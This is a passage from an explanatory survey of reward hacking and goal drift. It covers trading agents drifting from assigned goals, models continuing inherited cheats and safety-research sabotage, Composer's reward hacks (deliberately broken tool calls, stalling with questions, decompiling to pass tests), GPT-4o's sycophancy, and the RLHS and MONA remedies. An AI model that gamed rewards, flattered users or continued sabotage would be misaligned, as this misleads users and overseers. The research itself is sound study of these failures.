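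This was most likely when the reward model was too small to represent true quality, and using a larger one helped substantially. The reward model in that simulation also trained on only the 50 most recent samples. Keeping all the data, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, might have helped, because the reward model would have kept training on behaviour the policy had abandoned.

Gauthier and colleagues also tested a correction on a language model with 1 billion parameters. The correction compares two successive reward models to estimate which answers the current one overrates, then lowers those answers' scores. The corrected policy did slightly better than ordinary updating, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. A version that could consult the simulated human judge directly won 440 comparisons and lost 256, so comparing the two reward models identifies only part of the error.

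*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that when a policy and a reward model adapt to each other, they may settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

On balance, these results favour updating, but only when the new reward model learns from fresh judgements and retains what it learned from the old ones. Relabelling applies the new model to the whole buffer at once, so it can spread errors as quickly as it corrects them. In the example with A and B, if the new reward model had been the mistaken one, keeping the old labels would have protected the agent from its errors.

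### An early checkpoint as judge

*Consent-Based RL*, a 2026 proposal, argues that language models are roughly aligned before reinforcement learning and that this later training may corrupt them. It would therefore use a different kind of frozen judge, a copy of the model saved before that stage. During training, the copy would review each trajectory, and the model would learn only from those the copy approved. For example, the copy would reject a trajectory in which a delivery agent drove over the pavement and hit pedestrians, however much time this saved.

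Developers could also evaluate each trajectory with several checkpoints from different stages of training. If an early checkpoint approved it and a later one rejected it, or the reverse, a person would examine the case. Developers would know roughly when in training the verdicts diverged and could look for the cause there.

A frozen copy cannot learn new concepts. Suppose the delivery agent hits a box, and only the newer model understands that a person is inside. The old copy would approve the trajectory, and the newer model would learn that hitting such boxes is acceptable. Later checkpoints help only if one of them had learned to recognise the person before training taught it not to object. The author expects a model in this position to still regard the behaviour as wrong, much as a smoker may disapprove of smoking. Another suggestion is to train the old copy to predict what happens in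 the training environment, so that it learns the same concepts without being rewarded for acting on them. Neither idea has experimental support yet.

Commenters on the proposal objected that if the copy's approval decides what the model learns, training rewards the model for looking good to the copy. The same objection applies to any fixed reward model. One commenter thought a delivery robot would have little chance to learn how to deceive the judge, but that a language model, whose actions are text, would be much better at it. Optimisation against a frozen judge also produced the "galactic" stories.

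An old checkpoint would be safer to use for measurement than for reward. Baldo and colleagues could detect the fall in quality because their benchmarks stayed fixed and the policy never trained on them. Developers could similarly use the checkpoint to flag trajectories for people to examine, without including its scores in the reward. The policy would then have no direct incentive to evade detection, unless the developers began to select training runs by how few trajectories were flagged.

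## Trading agents that adopt the goal implied by an earlier record

A language-model agent can depart from its goal without any training. Its weights stay fixed during a task, but before each action it reads its context, which holds the same instructions each time and a growing record of what it has seen and done. Researchers who measure goal drift, a gradual departure from the assigned goal, study how this record affects the agent's behaviour.

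### A fund manager with two possible goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulated stock market in which an agent manages a fund's money. The standing instructions in its system prompt tell it either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is one quarter. The agent receives a budget and a list of stocks, can look up their emissions, and then buys and sells. The fast-growing stocks have high emissions, so the agent cannot serve both goals.

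In some runs, the agent also came under pressure to pursue the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal read that rival funds were earning more and received emails from pension funds complaining about poor returns. Once it began to drift from that goal, it received news articles praising the fund's new direction. No message included an instruction to change its goal. Messages worked best when they appealed to the model's tendency to be helpful, for example by mentioning pensioners.

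In other runs, the researchers tested goal switching. Under the system prompt, the agent was to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then minimise emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers varied the profit phase from 2 to 64 quarters and scored the ten quarters that followed.

The drift scores compare each run with a baseline run that had neither pressure nor a profit phase, and they range from 0 to 1. If the agent put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks in the baseline and 60% under pressure, its score for drift through action was 0.2. After a goal switch, a second score measured drift through inaction, which is how much more of the portfolio remained in stocks the agent should have sold than in the baseline.

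All four models drifted after 30 quarters of pressure when the prompt only stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. The two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9. Most of this drift disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

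The agents had more trouble with goal switching, even with the stronger prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had an action score above zero in 240 runs and showed only slight inaction after 64 quarters, when the record was about 86,000 tokens long.

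Forgetting does not fully explain the drift. At the end of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly described both phases of its instructions, then wrote that it was now choosing stocks purely for growth.

### Which part of the record matters

Arike and colleagues changed the record to find what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions cannot explain most of it. When they deleted the record but left the agent with the same portfolio, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase. These results suggest that the contents of the record cause the drift.

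Arike and colleagues suspected that the drift came from pattern-matching, in which the model continues the kind of behaviour it sees in its context. To test this, they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings and kept the messages it had received. Drift scores rose with the number of meaningless replies. But an agent that copies gibberish cannot buy or sell anything, so it gets a high drift score without adopting another goal. The correlations between these scores and the original drift scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, each based on only five phase lengths, and most were not statistically significant. They call this evidence only suggestive.

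A simpler task gives clearer support for the mechanism. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Among records of the same length, those with more errors led to lower accuracy at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. However, the inserted errors were arithmetic, so the results are not direct evidence about goals.

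In a final test, two of the trading agents exchanged records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought unsuitable stocks for the first time when it continued a record by GPT-4o mini. Most of the individual differences were not significant, but they raised the possibility that one agent's drift could pass to another.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

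*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility with newer models. Its score depends on the current portfolio and runs from 0, when all the money is in suitable stocks, to 1, when it is all in unsuitable ones. An agent can therefore return to 0 after a mistake.

When the models had the profit goal and faced 30 quarters of pressure to protect the environment, only GPT-4o mini drifted. The newer models' drift stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then had each newer model continue the record of one run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, for ten quarters under the same pressure. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally took it further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini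 recovered consistently.

In another test, GPT-4o mini had to minimise emissions for 32 quarters and then switch to profit. It failed to switch, and ten quarters later a newer model took over. In a third test, which involved no other agent, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt without announcement to require low emissions. The table shows which models consistently followed the goal in their instructions.

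| Model | After GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure | After GPT-4o mini missed the switch | After its own prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No |

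A "no" can mean that a model adopted the old goal or that it failed to correct earlier investments. In some runs, Qwen3-235B adopted the old goal and planned further emission cuts when its instructions called for profit. After the missed switch, however, most models put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old ones. Suppose GPT-4o mini had invested the same amount in low-emission stocks in each of 42 quarters, and its successor then invested that amount in profitable stocks for ten quarters without selling anything. Every new purchase would follow the instructions, but about 81% of the portfolio would still be in the wrong stocks, giving a drift score of 0.81. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told the agent to reallocate existing investments too, but it is better described as a failure to repair inherited mistakes than as the adoption of another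 goal.

The third test comes closest to re-scoring. The agent's purchases had been right under the old prompt but were wrong under the new one. In one run, the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked back at them, wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and began to minimise emissions. Re-scoring its past actions seems to have helped the model follow its current instructions. In the run that Menon and colleagues describe for the standard version, the model kept buying the stocks with the highest growth.

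Prompt clarity and a general tendency to put the system prompt above later messages only partly explain the differences between models. A clearer prompt helped GPT-5-mini a great deal but made little difference to most of the others. The tendency to favor the system prompt did not predict resistance to drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it drifted readily when it inherited a record.

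Whether an agent adopts the earlier goal also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, under pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, every newer model except Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned goal. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than trading. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue as doctors see them, which removes some of the earlier agent's mistakes, while unsuitable stocks stay in the portfolio until someone sells them.

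These experiments cover few records. All the successors in the pressure test continued the same run, and a different record might have been easier or harder to resist. They inherited the portfolio along with the record. The earlier test with an empty context suggests that the portfolio alone causes little drift, but that test used older models.

### Coding agents and sabotaged research

A later study suggests that resistance in one setting doesn't carry over to another. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and an instruction that favoured one value over another, while comments in the code argued for the opposite value. GPT-5 mini, which had resisted pressure in the trading task, was told to use a faster login check and skip a more secure one. By the ninth task, it broke this instruction in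 every run. It rarely drifted from security towards speed. Grok Code Fast 1 showed a different preference and dropped instructions to protect privacy.

Violations often increased as the tasks went on, but the agents had also read more comments by then. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of an agent's own record from that of repeated persuasion.

An agent also needs to know its goal before it can judge a record against that goal. In Voroshilov's *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent had to email a financial firm's clients while a manager kept asking for more recipients. It contacted people outside the permitted group in 4 of 15 runs when the prompt stated who was eligible (the abstract gives 2), and in 13 of 15 when the prompt left this out. The second figure partly reflects missing information rather than drift, because the agent had not been told who was eligible.

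In the closest recent counterpart to inherited drift, a stronger model took over from a weaker one that had cheated, for example by writing code to return the wrong answer that a faulty test expected (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*). The stronger model had to find the problem, fix it and report it honestly. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these tests on average, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon passed 98%, and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%.

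Most failures were in coding, where the leading models failed 56 of 165 runs. In 44 of them, the final code still contained the cheat. Many models noticed it and called it wrong but left it in place. In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed the new model a list of the earlier changes. Altered test files then remained in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17. The list helped less with code written to pass a faulty test, which remained in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22. The test measures whether a model repairs inherited work, not whether it would go on to cheat in new tasks.

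Models can also continue more serious misconduct, though they do so less often. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues gave four Claude models records in which an agent had already begun to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. No model sabotaged research when it started without such a record. The rates may be higher in real use, because all four models could reliably tell the test scenarios from real ones when asked.

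A model may also reject a record because it recognises that another model wrote it. This rarely happened in Kirk and colleagues' tests. But in Wang, Mahajan and colleagues' *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of inserted records of misconduct when asked who had written them. Wang and colleagues had no examples of the model's own misconduct for comparison, so some of these denials may reflect reluctance to accept bad behaviour as its own. If a model rejects only other models' records, a handover test will underestimate how readily it continues its own drift.

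### Testing whether re-scoring causes drift

None of these experiments trained the agents or changed a reward. When an agent drifted after a handover, it failed to judge the inherited record by its instructions, or failed to act on that judgement, and continued the behaviour in the record instead. This is evidence that an agent can pick up drift from its context, but not that re-scoring past actions during training causes drift. Re-scoring would have to cause drift by changing the weights, as in the cases of unstable learning under changed rewards.

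Researchers could use the trading task to test this by training three groups of agents on the same stored trades, always with a prompt to minimise emissions. The first group would be rewarded for low emissions throughout. For the second, a new reward model would re-score all the stored trades halfway through training and give some of the credit for profit. The third would train with the new reward model from the start. All three would then manage a new portfolio with an empty context and the same prompt.

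Suppose the re-scored agents bought more high-emission stocks than agents whose rewards never changed. If they bought no more than agents trained on the new rewards from the start, the content of the new rewards would be enough to explain the drift. If they bought more than those agents too, the change itself would be the likely cause, especially as the re-scored agents would have had less training on the new rewards. Each group would need several training runs, because a single run could drift by chance.

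Researchers could then repeat the test with GPT-4o mini's drifted record in the context. Training on re-scored trades might make an agent more willing to question an inherited record, or it might teach the agent that its stated goal is a poor guide to what earns reward. The second effect would make inherited drift worse, and it might not show up in a test with an empty context.

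## Composer and GPT-4o: products trained on user reactions

Unlike the trading agents, which never learned from anyone's reaction to their trades, a company with many users can train its models on user reactions, because people constantly accept, undo or complain about what its product does. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, has trained its own models this way. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

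### From reactions to rewards

Cursor started with Tab, a small model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

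The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever p is below 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

Composer, Cursor's larger model, works as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), argue that a simulation can copy the programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer. They therefore added a second kind of training:

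1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of the model.
2. A program converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor updates the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of tests, including CursorBench, which consists of tasks from the company's own engineers.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, the new version goes out to users.

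The cycle takes about five hours, and users typically react within an hour of a suggested edit, so the data stays on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues give two reasons for using fresh data. The first is that old data can cause overshooting. If users complain that Composer's explanations are too long, training on those complaints pushes the next version towards shorter ones. Continuing to train on the same complaints would then shorten explanations that were already short enough. The second reason is that user reactions are a noisy signal even at best, so each update needs a large batch, and stale data would make learning harder still.

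User reactions are noisy partly because each request gets only one attempt. In a simulation, the model can try the same task 16 or 128 times, and the program can compare the results, as GRPO does. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for Composer, points out that a real user sees one attempt. A bad reaction may then mean that Composer did poorly or that the request was hard.

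Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. Edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest and hard to judge because Jackson and colleagues don't give baseline rates, sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit had to stay in the codebase to count as kept.

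### Broken tool calls

Composer acts by calling tools to do things like open a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward.

Discarding examples with broken calls prevents them from being reinforced directly, but training could still make such calls more likely by discouraging valid attempts. Cursor has not published its reward formula, but suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a valid attempt receives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so training makes valid attempts less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must sum to 1, so the broken call becomes more likely. On a task that Composer completes 80% of the time, a valid attempt receives +0.6 on average, and the broken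 call becomes less likely. The model would therefore learn to break calls mainly on tasks it would otherwise have been likely to fail.

GRPO would remove most of this pressure, because the advantages of the valid attempts in a group sum to zero, however hard the task is. Cursor cannot use GRPO because each request yields only one attempt.

The problem was which records reached training, as with the lost gambles that hindsight experience replay never counted as failures. Cursor had discarded broken calls, so the model's own action decided whether a record was kept. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would now earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 for an honest attempt.

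### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply.

With Tab's simplified reward, an edit with a 15% chance of acceptance earns −0.10 on average, and a question earns 0. Tab is right to do nothing in such a case, because the user never asked for a suggestion. But a programmer who has asked Composer for a change still needs it, and the reward did not penalize leaving it undone. Jackson and colleagues add that a quirk in their reward function kept the incentive from ever reversing, but they do not describe the quirk.

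Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilised the editing rate, but it has not published the new formula. This repair is harder than the first one because a broken tool call is always a mistake, while a question is sometimes the best response. A flat penalty for questions would teach Composer to guess at what an unclear request means. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also mentions an evaluation for the opposite fault, editing code when the user only wants an answer.

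Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with real users but also harder to get away with, because people with work to finish notice when the model cheats. That holds only if their displeasure lowers the reward. When the model made a broken tool call, the user's reaction was dropped from the data, and when it asked a question instead of writing code, the user had no code to reject. In both cases, users could have been annoyed without lowering the model's score.

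### When a task takes hours

Cursor expects its agents to work in the background for hours and return to the user less often. It expects feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues were still adapting their training to this change.

Longer tasks conflict with the five-hour update cycle. If a user's verdict arrives a day after the agent started, Cursor may have released four or five newer versions by then. It can either train on data from an outdated policy or update less often. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was still shortening the interval between updates to make training stable but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew.

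Composer 2 can work beyond its context limit by summarising its progress and continuing from the summary, so a single final reward has to cover more actions. In its simulated training, every token in the resulting chain, including the summaries, receives that reward. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, this on average reinforces useful summaries and discourages those that lose critical information.

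### Textual hints in Composer 2.5

In May 2026, Cursor added a method that gives feedback at the step where something went wrong. *Introducing Composer 2.5* uses the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool. The agent gets the error message "Tool not found", then makes hundreds of valid calls and may well finish the task. One mistake among so many calls barely affects the final reward, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

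For such a step, Cursor inserts a short hint into the context just before the faulty message, in this case a list of the available tools. The same model then serves as both the teacher, which sees the hint, and the student, which doesn't. Suppose the student gives the missing tool a probability of 70% and a suitable existing tool 20%, while the teacher gives them 5% and 80%. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, for that turn only. The model should then choose the right tool in similar situations without the hint. The ordinary reward for the whole attempt still applies.

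HCAPO's hindsight scores only change how much credit the model's own actions receive, whereas Cursor's hint describes better behaviour, so the model learns where it went wrong and what to do instead.

The method needs a person or program to find the faulty step and know what would have been better. This is easy when there is an error message, but much harder when an early design decision causes trouble fifty turns later, which is when credit assignment matters most. Cursor used hints for a range of behaviours, including coding style and communication, but reports no comparison of training with and without them. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, so its better results are weak evidence that the hints helped.

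Those synthetic tasks led to new reward hacks. In one type of task, the model had to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program, and the reward depended on the program's tests. Composer 2.5 once reverse-engineered the format of a leftover cache file to recover a deleted function's signature. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Such solutions earn the same reward as honest ones if they pass the tests. Cursor found both hacks with monitoring agents.

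### The GPT-4o update

Composer's two hacks kept bad reactions out of the reward. In April 2025, OpenAI had the reverse problem with GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because many users reacted well to bad behaviour. An update that reached all users on 25 April made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began restoring an earlier version of the model on 28 April.

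OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces GPT-4o's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including ones involving memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough for that. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights or scores.)

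| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer gets the higher combined score once the primary signal's weight drops below about 57%, even though each signal still scores both answers the same as before.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A user can press thumbs-up as soon as an answer appears. If the answer praises a business plan, that rating comes before the user has spent any money on the plan. The rating is foresight approval from someone who may badly want the plan to be good. A programmer can at least run Composer's code before deciding whether to keep it.

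OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. None of them tested for sycophancy, and the A/B test relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it measured much the same thing as the new reward. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that test users preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

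The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests, let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results looked good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measurements of long-term usefulness, but gave no results. The same post treats users' daily, weekly or monthly return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, a measure on which the April version had done well.

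### Months later

Neither company reports whether its product's work turned out well months later. Cursor's best measure is whether an edit stays in the codebase, but an edit can stay because it works or because nobody has looked at it again. If Composer wrote a security hole that an attacker found six months later, the edit would count as successful until then. OpenAI gives no figures on what happened to people who followed ChatGPT's advice. Long-term satisfaction would not show whether the advice was good, since a person can remain satisfied with bad advice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and write that for some users the effects lasted weeks or months.

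Training directly on such late outcomes would be difficult. With a new version every five hours, an outcome that takes six months to observe arrives more than 800 versions later, and by then other people have usually changed the code too. It would be more feasible for Cursor to measure these outcomes by sampling edits from each version and checking six months later how many had caused bugs or needed rewriting. If the company kept the results out of the reward, it could use them to check whether the edits that users kept in the first hour were worth keeping.

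## RLHS and MONA: feedback after the consequences or before them

Immediate ratings can reward bad advice, and the real consequences may take months to appear. In January 2025, two groups of researchers proposed opposite responses. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a language model simulates the consequences of an answer, so the rater can take them into account when scoring it without waiting for the real ones. In myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), an overseer uses foresight to score each action by how promising it looks, and training deliberately ignores what happens later.

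### How an answer can sway its own rating

The value of advice depends on its consequences. As Liang, Hu and colleagues point out in *RLHS* (2025), a rater who scores a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict those consequences, and the conversation has just influenced that prediction.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. Buying an 8K set would be worth 1 to the customer, buying any other set −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer leaves and gets 0. If it lies, the customer buys a set, is 90% sure that it has 8K, and so expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The customer therefore rates the lie higher, although its true value is −1. A rater who first saw a simulation in which the set arrived without 8K would prefer the honest answer.

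Both ratings are averages of the same utility U over possible states of the world s. They differ in whose beliefs supply the probabilities:

Foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the rater's beliefs after the conversation

Hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs

The developer can have the simulator determine the facts without using the conversation, so that nothing the chatbot says can make them look more favorable. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator is good enough, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

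That argument applies to the facts about the world, but the answer still influences what the simulated customer buys. If the simulator wrongly assumes that all cheap sets have 8K, training can teach the chatbot to steer customers towards cheap sets. The chatbot can exploit this error even though it did not cause it, just as a policy can exploit the mistakes of a fixed reward model.

Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the rater has to see. If the rater sees N steps of consequences, the difference in value between two courses of action is off by at most

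γᴺ⁺¹ (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It concerns only how much of the future the rater sees. It assumes that what the rater sees is right.

### The shopping test

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly in a simulated shop. The chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and some also wanted the lowest price. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 therefore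 had a utility of 0.77.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, the rater and the simulator. It compared conversations in two shops and chose the better service, either straight after the conversation or after learning whether the purchased product met the customer's requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 comparisons and used them to train much smaller chatbots. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1.

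| Feedback in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the small model itself | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were very satisfied, but they would have been better off leaving the shop without buying anything. In one conversation, it told a customer that a $1,010 television had 8K resolution, although the listing did not specify it. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended the cheapest set that was certain to have 8K. The last row of the table supports the claim that a weak simulator can be enough, at least for questions as simple as whether a product has a certain feature. Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice had similar results.

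The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each took one of ten shopping scenarios with a chatbot based on Llama-3-8B. In each scenario, ten people used a version trained on immediate feedback and ten used a version trained on hindsight. All of them rated the service from 1 to 5, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and then the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

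| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The immediate ratings were almost equal, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other one. Immediate ratings are more informative when the chatbot has not learned to inflate them.

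The study has limits. Participants did not spend their own money, and the researchers assigned them their requirements. The chatbot's answers were prepared in advance for each scenario, so 200 ratings of ten scenarios are weaker evidence about the chatbots than 200 different conversations would be. Training used no human feedback. To justify using an AI rater, Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with the majority view of 30 people in each of ten scenarios. The two matched in all ten, which is encouraging, but a rater that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match all ten about 6% of the time.

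The effect of hindsight feedback on flattery is less certain than its effect on false product claims. A separate benchmark measures how much a model's replies shift with the user's stated preferences, with lower scores being better. The untrained model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight feedback.

Hindsight feedback could also miss a false claim when the rater saw only part of the outcome. In one conversation, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said only the $950 one did. The customer bought that one, and it met the requirement, so a rater who learned only about the purchased product would find nothing wrong. To notice the error, the rater would also need to know what the customer could have bought instead. Liang and colleagues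 call this fuller information "oracle hindsight", and satisfaction was more closely aligned with true utility when training used it.

### MONA: training each step by itself

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) concerns agents that take many steps and distinguishes two forms of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps that work together. An agent might first disable a sensor, which earns nothing, and later collect a reward that the sensor would have prevented.

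Ordinary reinforcement learning makes the first of those steps worthwhile because it passes credit back from the later reward. In state s, it favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. MONA removes these later rewards and adds the overseer's approval:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. MONA cuts the credit-assignment horizon to one step. The reward at the door would not count towards the delivery robot's choice at the depot, but an overseer who knew that the blue key opened the door would approve of taking that key. The robot would therefore learn the right choice without having to assign credit back over 99 steps.

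The agent can still carry out long plans if the overseer understands why each step is useful. In *MONA*, a blog post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe the agent's foresight as coming from the reward instead of from optimization.

Farquhar and colleagues support the method with a theorem about incentives. An agent has an incentive to control something if controlling it would improve the score that its training maximises. When choosing an action, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof traces which quantities influence which. Later rewards don't count towards the MONA agent's score for the current action, so it gains nothing by setting them up.

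The theorem does not rule out multi-step hacks. An action may look good to the overseer on its own merits and also happen to set up such a hack. A model might also have goals that training did not intend and commit its later steps to them. The agent also still has an incentive to control the approval, so it can gain by misleading the overseer.

Designers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. A longer horizon usually gives the agent more power to earn reward, whether as intended or by hacking, but there are exceptions. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10, and 100, and another gives −1, 10, and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path. With a horizon of two steps, it compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, for a total reward of −91 instead of 91. With three steps, it returns to the first path. Such cases prevented Farquhar and colleagues from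 proving that a shorter horizon always means fewer hacks.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in each experiment. In the two experiments that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced the first step.

**Test-writing.** The agent read a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but was not asked to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on passing the agent's own tests. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that were easy to pass. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. It earned high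 rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent earned lower rewards in training but did much better on those tests.

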